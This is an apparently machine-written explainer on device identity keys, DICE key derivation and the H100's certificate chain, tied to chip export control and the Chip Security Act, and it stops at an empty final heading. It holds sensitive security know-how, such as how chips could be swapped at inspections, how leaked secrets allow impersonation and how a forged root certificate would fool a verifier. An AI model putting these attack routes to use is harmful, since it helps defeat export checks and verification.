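# Device identity keys and attestation certificates in AI accelerators

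## What a device identity key proves, and who relies on it

A device identity key is a long-lived private cryptographic key, unique to one chip, whose matching public key is certified by the chip's maker. Many AI accelerators (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models) have one, including NVIDIA's H100. The chip receives its key at the factory, and the key should never leave the chip. A remote computer can then query the chip for its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The chip returns a signed reply, which the machine's owner should not be able to forge by editing a file or altering a driver.

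### One challenge and one response

A hospital might want to run a model on patient records using a rented H100 in someone else's data centre. Before sending the records, it would want evidence about the chip. Its checking software would act as the verifier, the party or program that examines a chip's certificates and reports.

The evidence rests on public-key signatures. The holder of a key pair keeps the private key sk secret and gives the public key pk to anyone who wants it. To sign a message m, the holder computes s = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with pk can then compute Verify(pk, m, s), which for practical purposes returns "true" only if the signer used the matching private key on exactly that message. In the elliptic-curve schemes common in chips, the private key is a large random number d and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, public point on the curve and dG is the sum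 of d copies of G. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to compute d from Q on today's computers.

To sign a long message, a signer first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (384 bits for SHA-384), and then signs that string, called the hash. Changing even one bit of the input produces a very different hash, and no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Hashes are also used to check firmware and configurations. The hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration is called a measurement, and a verifier can compare its 48 bytes with an expected value instead of needing a copy of the firmware.

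The exchange between the hospital and the chip then goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip gathers its measurements, adds the nonce and signs the lot. The result is an attestation report, which travels back together with the chip's certificates.
3. The verifier checks the signature, and checks that the report contains the nonce it has just sent.
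4. The verifier checks the certificates, one after another, up to one that it already trusts.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the data centre could record a good report, load altered firmware and then send the old report to every customer. A random 256-bit nonce will not appear in any earlier report, so a valid signature over it must have been made after the verifier sent it.

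A valid signature shows only that whoever replied can use some private key, and anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop. The verifier therefore also needs a certificate, a short signed file in which a certificate authority (CA) states that a given public key belongs to a named holder. The CA's own key needs a certificate too, and so on up the chain to a root certificate that the verifier obtained beforehand by some other route. The set of authorities and rules behind a family of certificates is called a public-key infrastructure (PKI). NVIDIA runs the one for its own hardware, which it describes on its NVIDIA Device Identity Services site as a "PKI for NVIDIA devices".

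At the bottom of the chain there is usually one more link. The device identity key seldom signs reports itself. It certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. The identity key stays the same for the life of the chip, while the attestation key can change, for instance when the firmware does. (DICE, a widely used standard for deriving such keys from one secret in the chip, works this way.)

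### Four claims in one report

Even if every check succeeds, the usual definitions of attestation don't make clear what the hospital has learned, because they combine several claims. NVIDIA (2025) describes device attestation as a process in which a device "proves its authenticity or identity to another entity", and includes the integrity of the hardware and software in the same definition. Authenticity, identity and integrity are separate claims, and people tend to assume a fourth without stating it. A single report can establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

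A device identity key most directly supports the claim that the chip is a genuine product of its maker. The certificate chain ends at the maker's root, so the reply came from something that can use a private key the maker certified. To conclude that the chip is genuine, the verifier must also assume that the key has stayed inside its chip and that the factory certified only keys belonging to real chips. Both assumptions can fail, and the ways they can fail account for much of the subject's difficulty.

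A report alone cannot establish that it came from a particular chip. The verifier also needs an earlier record of that chip's public key. If the hospital or an inspector recorded the key at installation, a signature that verifies against it a year later points to the same chip. Without such a record, the report shows only that one of the genuine H100s NVIDIA has certified replied. That is enough for a customer who only wants a sound chip, but not for someone checking whether chip number 417 is still in the building.

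Checking that firmware is approved means comparing the measurements in the report with reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values as signed bundles in the CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) format, and the certificates for checking the bundles come from the same Device Identity Services. A match shows that the firmware is the listed version, though that version may still have exploitable bugs. The comparison also depends on the measurements having been taken correctly by the hardware and unchangeable code that run first when the chip starts. Engineers call this hardware and code the root of trust because every later check relies on it working correctly.

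The exchange above gives no evidence for the last claim, that the chip that signed the report is also the chip doing the work. The signature covers a nonce and some hashes but not the hospital's model or its results, so a dishonest operator could reserve one genuine H100 for signing reports and run the job on other hardware. The usual remedy is to tie the report to an encrypted session. The chip signs its half of a key exchange, and the customer then encrypts the data under a key that only that chip and the customer's own protected software can compute. This works well for data the customer sends. It does much less for an outsider who wants to know what else the operator's chips have been computing, because the outsider sends no data and has no session with the chips.

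A serial number supports none of the four. Anyone with a label printer can copy a printed one, and moving a sticker or a heat sink from one board to another takes minutes. An identifier that software reads from the chip can also be faked, because it reaches the verifier through a driver and an operating system that the machine's owner controls and can change to report a different number. More fundamentally, an identifier is not a secret, so anyone who has seen it can repeat it. A chip with a private key can prove that it holds the key as often as anyone asks, without revealing the key.

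### Whole-chip substitution

Serial numbers fail most clearly against whole-chip substitution, in which someone replaces a complete chip with another and passes the replacement off as the original. Suppose a company imports 1,000 H100s under an export licence, and an inspector counts the boards and records their serial numbers. Some months later, the company sells 100 of the boards to a buyer who could not get a licence and replaces them with 100 others bearing copied labels. The inspector returns and again counts 1,000 boards with the right numbers.

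In this scenario, nobody has opened a chip or altered its firmware, so a check that looks only for tampering would find nothing. Gaming cards disguised as H100s would immediately fail a cryptographic challenge because they have no H100 certificate. But H100s borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection would pass as genuine and as running approved firmware. Inspectors could detect the swap only by comparing the chips' public keys with those recorded on the first visit.

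### Who relies on the keys

Makers originally built attestation into accelerators for cloud customers who use confidential computing. Their programs run inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. If a program also uses a GPU, the customer has to trust two devices, often from two companies. An Intel service gathers evidence separately from a CVM on an Intel processor and from an NVIDIA GPU. It checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's to an NVIDIA service, and returns both verdicts in one signed token. Two sound reports alone do not prove that the devices are connected to each other, so the fourth claim needs the encrypted session here too. These customers rarely care which individual GPU they are using.

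Device identity keys matter a great deal to governments that restrict the export of AI chips. Tens of thousands of controlled chips are exported in violation of US rules each year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has very few resources for tracking the chips, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. NVIDIA's chief executive no longer disputes the problem. He acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

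A signature doesn't show where the chip was when it signed, so an export authority also needs location evidence, for example from timing how long the reply takes. The key identifies the chip that the location evidence is about. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which data-centre owners install to monitor their GPUs, already combines the two. It collects measurements from each GPU while the GPU is running. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's own certificates, rooted in the company's root of trust, back the signatures on these measurements, and an NVIDIA service then verifies the result. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software already monitors more than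 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites. The inspections look necessary, because a GPU that somebody has unplugged and driven away sends no reports, and the owner of a GPU that stops reporting could have broken it, stored it or moved it to another country.

Verifying international agreements on AI requires the most from device keys. If two states agreed to limit how much computation they use to train large models, each would want to know that the other's declared chips were all still in place and had done the declared work. That requires all four claims to hold at once, against an opponent that has the chips in its own buildings for years and a national laboratory to work on them. A government might spend millions of dollars on extracting a key, but a cloud company probably would not, because cheating its customers would put its business at risk.

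### The Chip Security Act

Device keys have come closest to law in export control. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster introduced a House version six days later. According to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Foster wanted to confirm the presence of chips through cryptographic challenges, using technology the chips already have. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the looser text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that text, the Commerce Department must, within a year of enactment, require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted them. Periodic on-site audits or location checks by network signal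 would qualify, so a regulator could satisfy the Act without using device identity keys.

Whether chipmakers can meet even this requirement is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. Foster's account is weak evidence because he sponsors the bill and the remark was not in writing. NVIDIA's decision two weeks later to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers is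 better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least where the operator cooperates. It does not show that tracking would work when the operator does not cooperate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objected that the draft did not specify how anyone would verify location after an attacker had compromised the trusted hardware, or what would follow if users faked the signals.

In November 2026 lawmakers were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence authorisation act. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, had agreed to their inclusion the day before. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence package.

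## DICE: deriving a chain of keys from one secret in the chip

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard method for recomputing a chip's keys each time it starts, from one stored secret and the hashes of the firmware it is about to run. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body for hardware security, publishes the standard, which grew out of a Microsoft Research design called RIoT ("Robust Internet-of-Things"). In PCs and servers, a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) often stores the keys and signs records of the software that has started. In *RIoT*, England, Marochko and colleagues (2016) wanted to provide the same services on devices too cheap to carry a TPM. They also pointed out that a TPM runs complex software, and that a compromised TPM is unlikely to have a second TPM to help it recover.

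In DICE, only the first code to run can read the secret stored in the chip. All later code receives values computed from it. England and colleagues rejected the simplest design, which lets all the firmware use the secret, because a bug in any program with access could leak it, and there might then be no secure way to give the device a new one.

### From power-on to the first derived secret

The stored secret is the unique device secret (UDS), a random number that differs from chip to chip and is usually held in one-time-programmable fuses on the die. England and colleagues set 256 bits as the minimum length. No key computed from the UDS can be stronger than the UDS, so its length limits the strength of every signature the chip makes.

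The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) lays down what happens after each reset:

1. The reset starts the engine, normally a small program in read-only memory (ROM), and opens access to the UDS.
2. The engine hashes the next piece of firmware.
3. It feeds the UDS and the hash into a one-way function. The output is the compound device identifier (CDI), which is a secret despite its name.
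4. It shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
5. It starts the firmware it has just hashed and passes it the CDI.

The CDI is KDF(UDS, H(firmware)), where H is a hash function and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other input into a new secret. The KDF is one-way, so someone who has the CDI and the firmware hash cannot work back to the UDS. The standard suggests computing the CDI as either H(UDS ‖ H(firmware)), where ‖ joins two strings end to end, or HMAC(UDS, H(firmware)), where HMAC is a standard kind of hash that also takes a secret key. HMAC protects the UDS better, because a plain hash with the same algorithm gives only about half as many bits of security.

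The engine must also start the exact copy of the firmware that it hashed. If it hashed one copy and ran another, an attacker could replace the second copy between the two steps. *DICE⋆* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021), a mathematically verified implementation of the scheme, loads the firmware into the chip's working memory, then hashes and runs it there.

Chip designers can build the lock of step 4 in several ways. Some use a latch that software can close but only a reset can open. Others use memory that allows a single read, or a circuit that releases the UDS only while the processor is executing the engine's own instructions. While a debug port is switched on, any read of the UDS must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros. England and colleagues call the lock's protection temporal. Under DICE, the most valuable secret is available only for the first moments after a reset,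 so malware that takes over the machine an hour later cannot read it. A conventional security processor keeps its keys behind a barrier but has them ready for use at any time.

The engine hashes the firmware that the TCG calls First Measured Code, or layer 0. (England and colleagues gave the number 0 to the ROM code, so the layer numbers in their diagrams are one higher than the standard's.) Earlier versions of the standard called this firmware First Mutable Code, but the TCG changed the name because some makers put this code, too, in ROM or fuses, where nobody can change it. The chip's identity depends heavily on whether this code can change.

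### Repeating the step for every layer

Layer 0 has a secret and is about to start another piece of firmware, which is the position the engine was in. It hashes layer 1, computes a new CDI from its own, erases its own and hands over. Each later layer does the same for the one after it:

CDI(0) = KDF(UDS, H(layer 0))

CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), H(layer n+1))

CDI(n) therefore depends on the UDS and on every piece of measured firmware from layer 0 up to layer n.

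A chip must keep its CDIs secret, even from a verifier, so it uses each one as the seed for a public–private key pair. The same seed always produces the same pair, so the chip can recompute its keys at every start instead of storing them. The TCG calls the pair made from CDI(0) the DeviceID, and in this form of DICE it is the device identity key. In the factory, layer 0 outputs a certificate signing request containing the DeviceID public key, and the maker's CA uses the request to issue the key's certificate.

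The key pairs for higher layers are called alias keys, and the topmost one usually serves as the attestation key. In the implementation by Tao and colleagues, layer 0 computes the DeviceID pair as KDF(CDI(0)) and the alias pair for layer 1 as KDF(CDI(0), H(layer 1)). It then uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate containing the alias public key and the hash of layer 1. Layer 1 receives the alias private key but never the DeviceID private key, so it cannot sign itself a certificate with a false hash.

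### A worked example

Suppose a chip has three layers above its ROM: a small loader (layer 0), the main firmware (layer 1) and the program that answers verifiers (layer 2). Real hashes and secrets run to 256 bits or more, but four made-up characters are enough to follow the steps. If the UDS is 7c1e and the three hashes are a3f0, 5b92 and e4d7, then

CDI(0) = KDF(7c1e, a3f0) = 19c8

CDI(1) = KDF(19c8, 5b92) = d06b

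CDI(2) = KDF(d06b, e4d7) = 82fa

Each CDI yields a key pair, and the public keys are 41ab, c7e2 and 9f03. Three certificates connect them. The maker's CA signs a certificate containing 41ab, the DeviceID. The DeviceID private key signs a certificate containing c7e2 and the hash 5b92. Layer 1's private key signs a certificate containing 9f03 and the hash e4d7. When a verifier sends a nonce, layer 2 signs its report with the private key that matches 9f03.

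The next table shows what happens if somebody changes a single byte, first only in layer 2 and then only in layer 0.

| | Original | Layer 2 changed | Layer 0 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of layer 0 | a3f0 | a3f0 | 6e15 |
| CDI(0) | 19c8 | 19c8 | f4a1 |
| DeviceID public key | 41ab | 41ab | 6bd4 |
| Hash of layer 1 | 5b92 | 5b92 | 5b92 |
| CDI(1) | d06b | d06b | 37ce |
| Layer 1 public key | c7e2 | c7e2 | 085f |
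| Hash of layer 2 | e4d7 | 0c39 | e4d7 |
| CDI(2) | 82fa | 5d10 | b826 |
| Layer 2 public key | 9f03 | 2ad8 | e19c |
| Key in the maker's certificate | 41ab | 41ab | 41ab |

The change to layer 2 affects only the top of the chain. At the next start, layer 1 computes a new CDI and key pair for layer 2, then signs a new certificate that lists 0c39. The other two certificates remain valid, and the maker doesn't have to do anything. A verifier can tell from the certificates that the same chip is running a different program.

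The change to layer 0 alters every CDI and key, even though layers 1 and 2 are the same. The chip can no longer compute the private key for 41ab, and the maker has never certified 6bd4, so the chain no longer reaches the maker's root. The chip therefore fails verification although it is genuine. An inspector who recorded 41ab on an earlier visit could not tell a legitimate update of layer 0 from a swapped chip.

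41ab and its certificate work again as soon as the old loader is restored. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, a group that designs data-centre hardware, calls the certificate "deactivated" while the newer firmware is in place, and distinguishes this from revocation. The draft has contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom.

### Why a patch brings new keys

Suppose layer 1 has a bug that lets an attacker read d06b. The attacker can then compute layer 1's private key and sign certificates for any layer 2 hash, including the approved one, from a computer that contains no such chip. The maker fixes the bug and releases a new layer 1 whose hash is 8f4d. At the next start, layer 0 computes CDI(1) = KDF(19c8, 8f4d). The attacker has the old CDI(1) but not 19c8, so they cannot compute the new secret. Installing the patch therefore gives the chip new keys without a visit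 from a technician. England and colleagues considered this one of the main advantages of the design.

The stolen key still works after the patch, because the old certificate for layer 1 still carries a valid DeviceID signature. The attacker can go on posing as the chip with its old firmware until verifiers stop accepting the hash 5b92.

A bug in layer 0 is harder to recover from. A patch replaces the leaked CDI(0), but it also replaces the DeviceID, so the maker has to certify the new one. The old DeviceID key can't be trusted to certify the new one because the attacker may have the old key too. Tao and colleagues warn that issuing new certificates to devices in the field may mean recalling them or taking them out of service. They write that in most deployments the maker intends layer 0 to stay the same for the life of the device.

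Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the TCG left to manufacturers, avoids the problem by having the maker certify a key pair computed from the UDS alone. At each start, the ROM code derives this pair, signs a certificate for layer 0's key with it, and destroys the private key before layer 0 runs. In the example, a new loader would get a new key and a new certificate from the ROM, and the maker's certificate would remain valid. Android follows the same pattern, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*.

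The drawback of this arrangement is that it puts more code in the ROM, where nobody can fix a bug. England and colleagues wanted the ROM to do little more than compute a hash, because code that simple can realistically be free of exploitable errors. Under Google's profile, the ROM also has to derive key pairs, sign and produce certificates, which takes about 8 kilobytes in addition to the cryptographic routines. The extra code seems worthwhile if a verifier has to recognise the same chip over many years, because firmware updates then don't change the certified key.

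### What the certificates contain

A verifier can't tell from a public key such as 9f03 which firmware produced it, and can't recompute the key from the firmware's hash without the chip's secrets. The certificates therefore have to list the firmware hashes. The Trusted Computing Group defines a certificate extension for this purpose in its *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024). A draft revision (2026) gives the extension's fields, which include the firmware's vendor, model, version and hash, and a security version number that lets a verifier require a minimum patch level. Flags record conditions such as an open debug port or recovery mode.

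The draft requires the evidence to include every changeable value that went into a CDI. If the chip's keys change, at least one listed value must have changed, and the verifier can see which. Without this rule, if two chips had identical firmware but one was in debug mode, their keys could differ for no visible reason.

Each layer signs a certificate listing the hash of the layer above it, so the certificate is only as reliable as the layer that signed it. An attacker who controls layer 0 can run malicious firmware as layer 1 and certify it under the hash of the approved version. A verifier therefore starts at the maker's root and works upwards, checking the signature and the listed hash at each step. If a lower layer fails a check, an approved hash at the top does not show that the approved firmware is running.

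The extension also lets makers reject a bad firmware version everywhere. A revocation list normally identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, which is awkward here because the chips generate most of these certificates themselves and the maker may never see them. Under the draft, a list entry can describe the firmware instead, and a verifier then refuses every certificate that contains the matching measurement.

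The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) sorts certificates by what their keys are for:

- An initial identity certificate (IDevID) covers a key that the maker bound to the device during manufacture. The maker's CA must sign it, either directly or through a CA inside the device that the maker has certified.
- A local identity certificate (LDevID) covers a key that the device's owner certifies, normally after delivery.
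- An embedded CA certificate (ECA) covers a key with which a firmware layer signs certificates for other keys on the same device.
- An attestation certificate covers a key that signs evidence about the device.

A certificate can belong to more than one type. In the worked example, the maker's certificate for 41ab is both an initial identity certificate and an embedded CA certificate. The certificate for c7e2 is an embedded CA certificate, and the one for 9f03 is an attestation certificate.

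The profiles allow an initial identity certificate to carry a name that many devices share, as long as the certificate's key doesn't sign other certificates. To tell two chips apart, a verifier should therefore compare their public keys, not their names. Most chips have no trustworthy clock when they start, so their certificates can carry an expiry date of 31 December 9999, which by convention means "never". A stolen key therefore doesn't expire. The 2020 profiles required every embedded CA certificate to list an address where verifiers could find a revocation list. The draft revision, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), only recommends it.

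### Data that has to survive an update

Devices also use derived secrets to encrypt stored data, such as passwords or licence keys, so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it. Engineers call this sealing. England and colleagues noticed that the basic scheme is too restrictive. Patching a program changes its secret, so the new version can't decrypt files that the old version encrypted.

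Google's profile solves this by computing two secrets at each step, one for attestation and one for sealing. Leaving out some labels and lengths, the formulas for the first step are:

CDI_attest = KDF(UDS, H(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden))

CDI_seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority, mode, hidden))

At later steps, the previous secret of the same type replaces the UDS. "Code" is the hash of the next layer, and "configuration" covers security settings. "Authority" is a hash representing the public keys that the device uses to check firmware signatures. "Mode" records whether the device is in normal, debugging or recovery mode, and "hidden" is an optional value that appears in no certificate.

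An ordinary update changes the code but not the authority or the mode. It therefore replaces the attestation secrets from the updated layer upwards and leaves the sealing secrets unchanged, even if the updated layer is layer 0. Switching to debug mode changes both kinds of secret, so the debugger can't read the sealed data.

The sealing secret no longer depends on the code, so the device needs another way to keep malware from obtaining it. Google notes that sealing works well only if the device also refuses to start firmware without an approved signature. Even then, an attacker could reinstall an old signed version with a known bug and use the bug to read the data. The profile describes versioned sealing keys to prevent this. An extra hardware function produces keys for the current firmware version and all earlier ones, but never for later ones. After each update, the device re-encrypts its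 data under the newest key, which older firmware cannot obtain.

### Where the scheme breaks

DICE depends on every layer disposing of its secret before the next one starts. In the worked example, if layer 0 left a copy of 19c8 in memory, a register or the processor's cache, anyone who gained control of layer 1 could find it, compute the DeviceID private key and issue certificates for firmware that the chip isn't running. Google's profile also forbids a layer to offer later layers a service that uses its CDI, because being able to use the secret could be equivalent to having it. The hardware enforces the lock on the UDS, but the later secrets may have no such lock, in which case the firmware has to erase them itself.

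The DICE engine, which sits below layer 0, does not measure itself. The TCG allows makers to update the engine through their own secure process, and such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged. A verifier that sees the usual keys and hashes therefore can't tell whether the engine has changed, and has to trust the maker's update process. If the engine is in true ROM, nobody can update it, so any bugs in it can't be fixed.

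The hashes also describe firmware only as it was when it started. If an attacker exploits a bug in layer 2 while the chip is running, layer 2 still holds its attestation key and can sign a fresh nonce alongside an approved hash. The 2026 draft of the attestation architecture includes a flag that warns the verifier when the chip does not measure firmware again after loading, but setting the flag does not make the chip repeat the measurement.

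The worst failure is a leaked UDS. Firmware hashes are not secret, so someone with 7c1e can repeat the calculation on a laptop and obtain 19c8, d06b, 82fa and all the private keys. Patching the firmware doesn't help, because the thief can hash the patch and compute the new keys as soon as the chip does. The thief can also impersonate the chip running any firmware version, including versions the maker has not released yet. Changing the UDS would end this, but a chip that stores it in fuses usually can't change it.

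An owner can limit the damage by adding a secret of its own. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors, computes its local identity key from the UDS and "field entropy", random bits that the owner can burn into fuses when the chip arrives. A thief who read the UDS in the supply chain would still lack those bits. According to the Open Compute Project draft, a data-centre operator that certifies the local key protects itself against such thefts. This does little for an outside inspector who suspects the operator, because the operator chose the extra secret.

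### What a verified implementation proved

Errors in the engine and layer 0 are so hard to repair that Tao and colleagues set out to prove the code correct before it ships. Their DICE⋆, presented at USENIX Security 2021, was the first formally verified implementation of the two layers. They wrote it in a restricted form of F⋆, a language whose checker accepts a program only if it can prove that the program does what the programmer specified. A compiler translates the F⋆ code into C, producing 205 lines for the engine and 5,051 for layer 0. About two thirds of layer 0's F⋆ code deals with the certificate format.

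The proofs show that both layers compute exactly the secrets, keys and certificates in the specification and write nothing else to their outputs. They also rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows. No branch or memory address in the code depends on a secret, so an attacker learns nothing about the secrets from the code's timing or cache use. Another proof rules out faults in how the software turns certificates into bytes. Such faults might let an attacker load a malicious layer 1 and obtain a certificate with the hash of a good one.

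On a small commercial microcontroller, the verified engine took 689 milliseconds and a handwritten one took 786. Layer 0 took 208 milliseconds in the verified version and 313 in the handwritten one. The gap comes from the different signature algorithms and certificate libraries the two versions used, so the figures show only that verified code can be fast enough.

The guarantees depend on the proof checker, the compilers and 853 lines of unverified code specific to the microcontroller, including the bootloader and the routine that clears leftover secrets from memory. On this microcontroller, the function that should disable access to the UDS is empty, because the bootloader locks it later by leaving a special secure mode. The proof shows that the engine calls the lock at the right point, but it can't show that the lock works. Tao and colleagues also assumed that the maker issues certificates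 only to genuine devices. They excluded leaks during manufacture and several physical attacks, including deliberately induced hardware faults and reading secrets from the chip with an electron microscope.

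## How an NVIDIA H100 proves its identity, certificate by certificate

The NVIDIA H100 keeps its device identity key in fuses. It uses this key to certify an attestation key, which it computes from a fused secret and the hashes of its firmware. As in Google's version of DICE, a firmware update can change the attestation key but not the identity key. NVIDIA has published an outline of the scheme but few of the details. The fullest outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

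### Reconstructing a closed design

Gu and colleagues could not observe the closed firmware running on the H100's security processors, so they studied the software that communicates with those processors. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver (the part of the operating system that controls the GPU) and of nvTrust, its set of attestation tools. The researchers added logging to the driver to see which commands went to which processor, and they captured certificates and attestation reports in transit. For programs without public source code, they loaded a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and recorded the calls to it. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white papers but are worded to cover many possible designs.

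The researchers handled the certificates and reports themselves, so there is little reason to doubt their description of them. Their account of which processor does what inside the chip is less certain because they had to infer it. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors, but its software let them assign only one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

### The key and the processors around it

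NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the device identity key as a private key for 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures, unique to each chip. NVIDIA burns the key into the chip's fuses during manufacture, keeps the public key and destroys "all copies" of the private key. The wording suggests that the private key exists outside the chip for a time, and customers have only NVIDIA's word that no copy survives there.

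Four small processors take part in starting the GPU and attesting it. Three are on the H100 chip itself:

- The external root of trust, which only some boards have, is a separate security chip made by Microchip. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's firmware.
- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the first processor on the GPU to start, and it checks the firmware that follows.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver.
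- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected part of the GPU's memory and decrypts data arriving from the CVM.

According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the device identity key, and SEC2 also produces the attestation report. Some of NVIDIA's statements are inconsistent with this.

### Starting the chip

An attestation report is only as reliable as the firmware that produces it, so each processor checks the next one's firmware before it runs. The order is external root of trust, FSP, GSP, SEC2, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum under the title *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. Gu and colleagues attribute the answer to an NVIDIA engineer. Together with the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it gives the following sequence:

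1. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, and checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver waits for the FSP to finish, then sends it a message about the next piece of firmware. The message contains the firmware's address in memory, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
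4. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the firmware on the GSP.
5. That firmware checks and loads the GSP's main program, the resource manager.
6. The GSP starts SEC2.

The driver supplies much of the firmware, but it can't substitute its own because the chip runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP checks the signature against the public key in the driver's message. The FSP must also check that this key is NVIDIA's, although the documentation doesn't describe that step. Otherwise, a malicious driver could send its own key with a matching signature.

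The firmware in step 4 is the GSP-FMC. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", the old DICE name for layer 0, while the kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller". The DICE reading fits what the chip does next. After loading and checking the GSP-FMC, it combines the fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive the attestation key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Nertney adds that the chip repeats the derivation at every full reset.

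The driver and the GSP also set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves and agree on keys. They agree on one shared secret, then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The driver runs inside the CVM, so the machine's operator can't read the keys.

In confidential mode, the GPU also closes most of the control registers through which the operator could normally inspect or reconfigure it. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not publicly documented most of these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042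 are dangerous and asked NVIDIA to explain why each has to stay open.

### The five certificates

The verifier can run inside the CVM or on a remote server. NVIDIA calls its own remote verifier the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. With NVIDIA's current attestation software, a customer inside a CVM can start the whole procedure with one command, "nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local". The verifier begins by collecting the certificate chain, which Gu and colleagues found has five certificates:

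| Certificate | What it vouches for | Who signs it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This attestation key belongs to this chip | The chip, with its device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | This device identity key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner CA | GPU |
| Provisioner | This CA may certify individual GPUs | NVIDIA's model CA | Driver |
| Model | This CA may certify provisioners for a type of GPU | NVIDIA's root CA | Driver |
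| Root | Nothing beyond itself | The root CA itself | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The attestation certificate is the only one the chip makes itself. The device identity certificate contains the public key that someone would record to recognise the chip later. Gu and colleagues associate this certificate with the GSP's read-only boot code, which nobody can change after manufacture. According to Nertney, a verifier can get the certificate from the GPU or look it up in NVIDIA's Device Identity Service, using an identifier embedded in the chip. A verifier can therefore compare the GPU's copy with NVIDIA's.

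NVIDIA explains the provisioner level most clearly in its documentation for the security chips in its network switch trays. There, NVIDIA says the equivalent authority "directly certifies and provisions" device identities, and that each manufacturing site has several. The level above it is at NVIDIA's headquarters. If the H100 follows the same pattern, a provisioner certificate covers the signing equipment at one factory, and NVIDIA could stop trusting that equipment without replacing the root.

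The model certificate distinguishes one type of GPU from another. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction among the authorities that sign its reference measurements. One authority in a sample from NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is called "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002", and GH100 is the H100's chip.

### Why the verifier brings its own root

The last three certificates reach the verifier through the driver, which is ordinary software that an attacker may have altered. This matters little for the provisioner and model certificates, because the verifier can check their signatures. The root certificate is self-signed, so its signature shows only that its creator had the matching private key.

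An attacker could generate five key pairs on a laptop, make a root certificate with NVIDIA's name on it, use it to sign a model certificate, and continue down to an attestation certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. Every signature in this chain would be valid, so a verifier that accepted the root certificate supplied by the driver would find nothing wrong.

The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy. The attacker's model certificate then fails the check, because NVIDIA's real root key never signed it. The check is only as trustworthy as the verifier's stored root, so whoever prepares the CVM's software has to obtain an authentic copy and protect it from changes.

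### From the certificates to the report

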